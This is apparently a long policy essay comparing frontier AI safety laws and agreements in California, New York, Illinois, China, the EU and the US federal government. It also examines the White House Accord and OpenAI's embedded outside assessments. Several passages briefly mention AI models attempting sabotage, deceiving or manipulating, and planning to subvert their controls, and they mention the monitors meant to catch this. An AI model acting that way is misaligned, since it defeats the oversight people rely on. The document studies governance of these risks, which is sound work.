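Supporters answer first that a legislature would write the wrong details into law. Anthropic values S.B. 53 for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out safety measures, and its own history gives the argument some weight. Its original 2023 policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter deadline had led its teams to favor frequent tests over good ones. It also dropped a rule that set aside 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities, and another that required a fixed safety margin between tests, because nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. If California had copied the 2023 policy into a statute, companies would have had to keep following rules that Anthropic itself had abandoned after a year.

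But Anthropic alone judged whether those changes were improvements, and a company has obvious reasons to find its own rules too strict. A law could also be flexible about methods but not goals, for instance by requiring a company to show that its safeguards withstand expert attack while letting it choose the tests.

Publication also lets researchers and journalists compare companies and see which promise less, because every large developer has to cover the same ten subjects. The assessments by METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute depend on published frameworks, and several companies had none before governments began to press for them. The comparison is still rough. The legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings but prescribed no common tests or units, so one company's second tier can differ a great deal from another's. Brookings wonders whether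 the reports will become boilerplate.

The ban on false statements gives S.B. 53 more force than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Before S.B. 53, a company that exaggerated its safety work risked mainly embarrassment. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty, and can compare the public version of a document with the original that the company had to keep. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

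The most ambitious defense of S.B. 53 is that governments should gather evidence before they prescribe anything. On this view, incident reports and published test results will show legislators which practices work, and stricter rules can follow. Singer and Phillips-Robins praise the law's "evidence-generating" measures, though Singer is not neutral, having been a lead writer of the state-commissioned report whose principles the law follows. Tran notes that some prominent opponents of S.B. 1047, including the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks and the former White House adviser Dean Ball, praised S.B. 53 as more balanced. S.B. 53 may therefore have been the strongest law available, even though critics call it too weak.

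This argument holds only if the state acts on what it learns, and so far California has continued to act. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws creating a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. On November 18 the state recommended legislation with safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies, according to Varona's (2026) *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. These closely match the gaps that ARI listed. But California took both steps before it had the evidence S.B. 53 was supposed to supply, since the state's first annual summary of incidents under the law is not due until 2027.

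ARI's worry about copying S.B. 53 at the federal level is more serious. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct its laws, while Congress can take years to update a law even when most members agree. A federal version that overrode state laws could therefore leave regulation stuck at the evidence-gathering stage.

### When "we will pause" becomes "we may consider pausing"

A company's safety framework might say, "If a model reaches our highest danger threshold before safeguards are ready, we will pause training." A year later, with a rival close behind, the company could change "will pause" to "may consider pausing."

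Anthropic made a milder version of this change in February 2026. Under its first policy, from 2023, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delay if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protections fall short of theirs. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

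Under a publish-and-follow duty, California would first have to determine which document contained the promise. Anthropic made its promise in its voluntary policy, not in its legal framework, so it could rewrite the promise without justifying the change to the state. The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also fits the law's broad definition of a framework, but would have to persuade a court.

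Now suppose the promise was in the legal framework. The model reaches the threshold on March 1 and training continues. The company adopts the new wording on March 10 and publishes it with a justification on April 9, within the 30 days allowed. It broke its framework for nine days, or for 39 if the old wording binds it until publication (S.B. 53 leaves this open). The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, but only if someone inside the company revealed what happened in March. A misleading justification could bring another penalty, for example if the company cited new research when its real reason was the rival. But the state could not object to the new wording itself or order a pause. Once the new wording applies, the company cannot break the promise, because "may consider" is compatible with anything it does.

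Anthropic predicted that under S.B. 53 companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly." That prediction holds for a company that publishes a report admitting to an unacceptable risk and justifying the release anyway, but the publicity may not achieve much. Williams and Freund argue that such a report would provoke a weaker reaction than breaking a pause promise, which would draw public scrutiny and perhaps regulators.

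When a law refers to an outside standard, its effect depends on what the standard requires and how binding the law makes it. OpenAI's legal framework cites ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NIST framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends halting development while a system poses unacceptable risks. If a law made that guide binding, the state could act against a company that kept training such a system, regardless of the company's own policy. S.B. 53, however, only requires a company to describe how it incorporates such standards.

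A law that bound companies to industry consensus would be less dependable. METR counted eight companies out of 12 with conditions for halting development, which looks like a consensus the state could cite. But each company that weakens its promise also weakens the standard for the others, so the companies could lawfully abandon the practice if they did it together. Four leading companies had weakened their promises by July 2026.

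Under a reasonableness standard, a court would pay little attention to the edit and would ask whether a careful developer would have continued, given what this one knew about the model. The old promise would be useful evidence for the state, since it shows that the company once considered a pause both necessary and possible. The company would answer that its rivals had not paused either. That defense would help, but it would not be decisive, because American courts can find a whole industry careless. A federal appeals court did so in 1932, when it held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, though few tugs had them at the time.

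The state would have difficulty proving its case. Anthropic warns in its policy that one party's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's," and a judge would have to choose between expert witnesses on a subject with few settled methods. The wording of the law matters too. The ban in New York's 2025 bill applied to releasing a dangerous model, so a company that trained one and kept it in-house might not have broken it.

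The EU code of practice deals more directly with decisions to develop, release or use a model. Measure 4.2 requires signatories to base these decisions on whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). A signatory that judged the risk unacceptable and kept training would break the code even if the wording in its own framework was "may consider pausing." The company still defines what counts as acceptable, so it could loosen that definition instead of pausing. But the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework, could then argue that the new definition falls below the state of the art and that the company no longer complies with the AI Act. A company that left the code would still have to satisfy the AI Office.

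**Licence or release approval.** If a company could not go ahead without an agency's permission, the agency would have little reason to care about the company's wording. The effect on a pause depends on which step needs approval. The agency that Anthropic sketched in June 2026 could, in extreme cases, restrict even a model already in use, but would have no power over training. To enforce a pause in training, the state would have to require a licence for training as well, which is closer to what Microsoft proposed in 2023.

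Anthropic has conceded much of the case for outside judgment. In the policy that dropped the pause promise, it wrote that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. S.B. 53 still leaves that decision to each developer.

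## What changes between the first draft and the final law

California's first attempt to regulate AI developers did not give them the freedom that S.B. 53 does. S.B. 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. Legislators in California and New York later dropped most of these requirements, and the public record shows when and sometimes at whose request.

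### How to trace a company's influence

To trace a company's influence on a law, a researcher compares the dated versions of the text, notes when each duty enters or leaves, and looks for a letter, hearing or meeting in which someone asked for that change. A match is stronger evidence if the request was unusual, such as a specific number of days, and strongest if a legislator admits the reason for the change. The researcher also counts failed requests, because a company that asks for twenty changes and gets two has less influence than the two successes suggest.

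Almost every change could also have other explanations. The governor may have threatened a veto, other lobbies may have wanted the same change, legislators may have worried about the cost of a new agency, or the federal government may have pressed the state to back off.

S.B. 1047 gave companies 72 hours to report safety incidents. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for 15 days, arguing that a shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. Legislators kept the 72 hours in that bill, but a year later S.B. 53 allowed 15 days. The new deadline may have come from Anthropic's request, but the EU code of practice also allows 15 days for some incidents, so legislators may have taken the number from there instead.

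### S.B. 1047: the letters, the amendments and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced S.B. 1047 in February 2024. The first version required developers to make a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. Some early changes made the bill stricter. That summer, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed outside audits starting in 2028. It also proposed letting a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, update the definition of covered models.

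On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. Under its plan, each company would write and publish its own safety protocol, and the state would not prescribe the content. Before any harm occurred, the state could punish only companies that failed to publish or implement a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. In exchange, a company with a poor protocol would be more likely to be held liable if a catastrophe happened. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal.

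Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Comparing that list and S.B. 53 with Anthropic's letter shows which of the company's requests were adopted at once, which were adopted a year later and which were not adopted.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | S.B. 1047 after the August amendments | S.B. 53 as signed in 2025 |
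|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency takes over its main duties | No such agency |
| Before harm occurs, punish only missing, ignored or dishonest protocols and imminent danger | Fines only for harm or imminent danger, but courts can still step in earlier | Fines for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken frameworks |
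| Make liability for a catastrophe depend on the quality of the protocol | Adopted | No such rule |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Checks stay | No such checks |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Lighter duties for contractors | Contractors left out |

There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the August amendments. Wiener said the amendments took its concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Others had also asked for changes. Calvin credits both startups and larger companies with the removal of a rule on uniform pricing, and says that a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning protects open-source developers. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered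 AI objected that the changes appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" while ignoring academics and the open-source community.

Some changes also went against the companies. Wiener expanded the board overseeing the rules from five members to nine and let the state set binding rules for auditors. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and what the company had proposed. Anthropic thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain, and it named the rules for auditors as a concern.

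The same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing mainly that the federal government should regulate dangers such as biological weapons because they are matters of national security. It didn't mention audits. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the bill, so the leading developers had no common position.

Others opposed the bill more firmly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had written that it would hinder innovation and investment, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, called the requirements premature and asked for a veto. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress had asked Newsom for a veto on the day of the amendments. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote again four days later, and acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems." OpenAI cited the members' objections in its own letter, so it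 is hard to tell which arguments reached Newsom from which opponent.

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). Newsom (2024) vetoed it on September 29. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

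Newsom's first objection to S.B. 1047 does not explain well why he signed S.B. 53 a year later. S.B. 53 has the same computing threshold, and it leaves out even more small developers because most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The new law, however, demands less of the companies it does cover. By then Newsom also had the evidence he had asked for, in an expert report. But the burden on companies probably mattered more to his decision than he acknowledged in the veto message, where he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

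### S.B. 53: the experts recommend audits and the legislature removes them

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The experts recommended requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and having independent third parties assess the risks of models. They compared the AI industry with the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. They also thought that a computing threshold works best as an easy first filter, and that governments need a way to update it.

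S.B. 53 began in early 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. On July 8, after the experts' report came out, Wiener added the duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025) describes the committee's later amendments, including one that required annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own protocols. The committee took the idea from the report but delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

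Wiener narrowed the bill again in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes and wrote that they were made "to address opposition concerns." The table shows the main changes.

| Provision | After the committee's July amendments | September text, later signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Annual, from 2030 | None required |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
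| Changing who the law covers | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of risks from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |

The evidence is unusually direct because the legislature's own staff named the reason, but it doesn't show which opponent asked for which change. The committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, would drop their opposition if legislators amended the bill. Anthropic supported it.

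Trade groups make a company's influence harder to trace. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, although neither had championed it. But Lima-Strong reports that trade groups with some of these companies as members had urged him to veto it. Someone who read only the companies' own statements would think they had been relaxed about the bill.

The main rival explanation for the removal of the audit requirement is that Wiener had reason to fear a second veto, since Governor Newsom had already vetoed one bill with audits in it. But Newsom's own experts had recommended outside assessment. The shortage of qualified auditors, raised in comments on a draft of their report, does not explain the removal well either, because the 2030 start date already allowed for it.

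The July text counted a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it damaged property, but the September text required death or injury. Removing property damage helped create the gap that Wiener later called a mistake, when the law did not cover a hack involving an OpenAI model.

Anthropic warned Newsom in a 2024 letter that, with transparency rules alone, companies could adopt "very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It proposed giving companies flexibility in exchange for a stronger incentive, such as liability. Anthropic later endorsed S.B. 53, although the law gives companies that flexibility without such a liability rule.

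### New York's RAISE Act moves toward S.B. 53

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. New York governors can negotiate substantial changes, called chapter amendments, with legislative leaders as a condition of signing. Hochul used them to bring the bill closer to California's new law, as the Future of Privacy Forum had predicted in the autumn that she might.

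The most important provision deleted was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped provisions of this kind because industry opposed them and because they seemed too prescriptive. A requirement for outside audits was also dropped after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Developers now have to disclose only whether they use outside evaluators. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's.

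The final law also lacks the whistleblower protections, but accounts conflict on when they were removed. Bennett describes them as part of the bill that the legislature passed in June, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum lists them among the provisions that S.B. 53 had and the passed bill lacked. The date matters for tracing influence because Hochul's negotiations cannot be the cause if legislators removed the protections before passing the bill.

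Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the bill, and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticized it. But some of the final changes broadened the law, which lobbyists are unlikely to have requested. The signed text covers the risk of losing control over a model, and it lowers the number of deaths that count as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Both changes copy California's S.B. 53. CSIS suggests that law had a "lock-in effect," becoming the benchmark that other states moved toward. This effect explains the final text better than company pressure alone, though New York kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

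An earlier version also covered models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's outputs. Legislators probably added this provision because of DeepSeek's R1, a cheap but capable Chinese model released in January 2025. CSIS thinks they removed it after realizing that developers could build small, dangerous models in other ways.

The federal government was also pressing the states. In December 2025, the month Hochul signed, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. Hochul would have had reason to prefer a text that resembled a law already in force in another state, regardless of what the companies wanted.

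### Illinois keeps the audits

S.B. 315, which Illinois adopted in 2026, follows California's law on most points. Both set the same deadlines for reporting incidents, use the same 50-death threshold and address the loss of control over models. But S.B. 315 also requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Auditors must report any violations they find and can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that this could discourage the independent researchers who now do much of the outside testing.

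The companies' positions had changed by then. OpenAI, which had opposed S.B. 1047 two years earlier, endorsed the audits in Illinois. Anthropic and Google also proposed some form of outside checking in 2026. Audit requirements had failed in California and New York, where the industry opposed them, but survived in Illinois with a leading developer's support.

This is the clearest sign in the four histories that company support matters. But Illinois legislators may instead have kept the audits because the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model that spring had made them more worried about AI than California legislators were the year before. Both explanations could be true, since the same alarm may have led OpenAI to expect some regulation and to see audits as a tolerable form of it.

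### The CSIS comparison and Anthropic's 2025 proposal

CSIS researchers compared the nine texts from the opening chapter provision by provision, up to June 2026. The nine include these four bills, the international texts, two pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and a proposal that Anthropic published in July 2025. The researchers chose Anthropic's proposal over other companies' safety frameworks because Anthropic wrote it as advice to legislators and published it while they were debating the main state bills.

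The nine share four measures, all built around a published safety framework, but differ much more on what they cover.

- **Who has duties.** S.B. 53, RAISE and the Massachusetts bill cover only developers. Illinois and Michigan add outside evaluators. S.B. 1047 would also have covered the companies that rent out computing power.
- **Which models.** The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower than the main American one and catches about fifteen more models, by CSIS's count. EU officials can also designate a smaller model themselves.
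- **Which risks.** All the American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. The EU adds harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation.
- **How much harm.** Most American bills count only incidents with more than 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. S.B. 1047 set the damage at $500 million, and the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment.

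Anthropic's proposal contained all four common measures. It also called for system cards, whistleblower protection and a ban on lying about compliance, all of which are in S.B. 53. One detail of the bill, its revenue threshold, can be traced to the proposal itself. When the privacy committee added a threshold of $100 million in July 2025, Bennett noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned that figure. The legislature raised it to $500 million two months later.

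The other similarities are weaker evidence of copying. Wiener's July 8 text already contained most of the same duties and appeared within days of Anthropic's proposal. Both followed the experts' report, and Anthropic had been asking for several of these measures since 2024. S.B. 53 also goes beyond the proposal by requiring companies to describe how they protect model weights. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's proposal left out security, given its importance to AI developers.

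The four common measures are not clear evidence of a global consensus, because two of the nine texts came from companies or from negotiations with them. A measure can be common to all nine only if Anthropic proposed it and the signatories in Seoul accepted it, so the comparison could not have found agreement on a duty that these companies rejected. This is one reason the four measures don't include outside testing, which the EU code and Illinois require.

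CSIS also concludes, correctly, that the strictest bills failed while milder ones, closer to what companies already do, became law. But of the six state bills, only S.B. 1047 had failed, while three had passed and two were pending. The evidence is stronger for individual duties than for whole bills, because shutdown requirements and release bans were dropped in more than one place. Illinois is an exception, because its law is stricter than California's and passed later.

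### China's rules on generative AI

China also softened its rules, though there was no public lobbying campaign. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and a final version in July that relaxed several strict duties.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
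| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is truthful, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Prohibited output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Providers must correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) where no other law applies | No amounts of its own; existing laws apply |
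| Scope | Research and development of products meant for the public | Exempts companies that do not offer the service to the public |

The final text still required that content reflect "core socialist values" and that providers whose services can influence public opinion undergo a security assessment.

The changes plainly helped AI companies, but the usual evidence that companies caused them is missing. The regulator accepted comments until May 10 and did not publish them, so nobody can match the edits to letters, as people can in California. Chinese legal scholars had also publicly criticized the draft as too strict. The government had its own reasons to relax the rules, because it wanted a strong AI industry. On April 28, during the comment period, the Communist Party's Politburo called for more attention to developing general-purpose AI and supporting innovation. Six other government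 bodies, including the ministries responsible for industry and for science and technology, then joined the regulator in issuing the final text.

### Shared ideas or company pressure

CSIS argues that laws and company practices "evolved together" from late 2023 to 2025, because the same people worked on many of them. It does not think that American states copied Europe. Yoshua Bengio supported S.B. 1047 before he helped lead the drafting of the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the EU code and a co-author of the California report. State legislators coordinated their bills, and many of the same civil society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, some funded by the same philanthropies. The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so legislators everywhere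 heard from the same ones.

Companies' influence through published work, which anyone could read and criticize, explains well how the duties got into the bills. The idea of a published safety framework, for example, passed from companies to governments and experts and back again, with no need for a lobbyist to insert it. The privacy committee added capability thresholds to S.B. 53 after noting that the experts had quoted them from documents by Google and OpenAI.

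Shared ideas explain the deletions much less well. Bengio, the California experts and many of the civil society groups wanted outside assessment of models. If their views had decided the matter, S.B. 53 would still require audits. The legislature added audits on the experts' advice, then removed them in response to opposition. Direct pressure, mostly from trade groups, is the better explanation, although Newsom might have vetoed the bill if the deleted provisions had stayed in. CSIS itself attributes several deletions to industry opposition, so its account is compatible with this one.

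If shared ideas matter most, duties that experts agree on should return once legislators have more time and evidence. California's September 2026 laws on independent audits fit this prediction, since the state had dropped audits from S.B. 53 a year earlier. But OpenAI had changed its position on audits by then, so their return also fits the view that companies decide what passes.

### The Great American AI Act

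On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before formally introducing a bill. According to CSIS, the draft's frontier AI section has the same core as the state laws. It also uses independent verification organizations, private bodies that check AI companies, as Virginia and Connecticut had recently done.

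The draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. This is much milder than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered and dropped in 2025, but it could still leave the federal text as the only law on AI development during that time. Trade groups got audits removed from one state's bill in 2025, and audits reappeared in another state's bill a year later. Under preemption, states could not restore a duty that Congress deleted until the three years were over.

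Congress has not passed the act. If it doesn't before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce a new bill. There would be a series of versions to compare only then, and the comparison would start with the companies' written comments on the June draft.

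## Letting companies set the standards and choose the auditors

A legislature delegates when it sets a goal in law and leaves another body to work out the details. For example, if a law requires developers to keep adequate control over the models they use internally, someone still has to decide what share of a model's sabotage attempts a monitoring system must catch, and someone has to visit the company and check. Companies often have seats on the body that sets that share, and they often hire the auditors. Governments can also delegate through an agreement instead of a law, as the White House did in September 2026.

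### Two bodies that write AI standards

The European Union leaves much technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and in May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. These standards are for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, so they do not replace the code of practice for frontier developers. A company that follows a finished standard gets a presumption of conformity, which the code's signatories lack.

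National bodies appoint the committee's experts and cast the votes. Employers usually pay for the experts' time, which favors organizations that can afford years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in January 2025, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committee's first draft written specifically for the Act, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until that October.

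The Commission keeps some control over the standards. A standard has legal effect only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal, and the Commission can write its own specifications if the committee does not deliver a standard.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The members fund and govern it. The Forum publishes technical reports, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Its report on outside testing (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) distinguishes assessors who check how a developer reached its conclusions from assessors who apply their own methods. The report leaves developers to decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply they should look. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026)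 also recommends ways to design such tests, which OpenAI hopes will inform later standards. A regulator would want the practical knowledge in both documents, but nobody outside the industry had to approve them.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Its text fits on one page. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of control:

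1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
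3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people running the controls and both sets of auditors, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They said it may make sense over time to turn these steps into laws or regulations, and committed to them either way. The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

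The original text had no deadlines. On December 3 the six companies, with SpaceX having replaced xAI, met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
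| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies have to hire an auditor by December 31, but the auditor has no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The January standards are internal, so each company can set its own minimum. The companies commit only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

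The six signatories therefore write the joint standards, and each chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

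Competitors who agree on standards also risk breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, is a vice chair of the task force. That may reassure the companies about the current administration, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

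In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes keeping the cooperation but putting it under a government agency. Congress would require every large developer to join a self-regulatory organization like FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers and was also Google's model for its FARO proposal. Thomas would build the organization from the Frontier Model Forum. Each company would have a board seat alongside independent directors, and company fees would pay for staff at market wages.

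A new federal agency would have final authority over the body's rules and penalties. The U.S. Constitution more or less requires this, because Congress cannot give a private body government power without supervision. Major rules would go through public comment, while small ones, such as an updated benchmark, could take effect at once unless the agency suspended them. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit more tests before release. The body could fine a company that skipped them and suspend the model.

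The strongest argument for this plan is that membership would be compulsory. A careful company would no longer lose customers to a careless one, and a statute could protect joint rule-writing from antitrust suits. The Accord provides neither protection. But FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, while an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas answers that a dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands of brokers, which is true, but a supervising agency that learned most of what it knew from those companies would find it hard to overrule them.

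### Who picks, pays and limits the auditor

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues that the Accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). A company could even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is easy to see in the Accord's text.

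OpenAI's arrangements are the most detailed example so far. On November 16, 2026, it announced agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said these "embedded assessments" support its commitments under the Accord. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior.

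| Question | Terms of the Transluce pilot |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the staff? | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve each person |
| Who pays? | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who decides on access? | OpenAI; Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Who controls the report? | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
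| What must stay out of it? | Any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Who sees the full version? | The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

By refusing a fee, Transluce removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But OpenAI still controls what Transluce can look at, and the public will learn nothing about the internal-only models, which may be the most capable ones. The safety committee will see the results for those models, so the arrangement informs the board much better than it informs a regulator.

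The other groups have different terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

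Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In the same report, OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

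The lack of standards is a fair defense for a first attempt, but it also means that OpenAI is setting precedents for how companies treat their assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI gave each group different terms. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.)

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the four groups credible and their work valuable, but says none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check would be an audit, while most of the planned work is third-party evaluation of models and tests. The Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator," so a company can choose the kind of scrutiny it finds easier to accept. Apollo will at least examine whether OpenAI could detect a model's plans to subvert its controls,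 which is close to what the Accord asks for.

Time also limits what outside investigators can review. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach and had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

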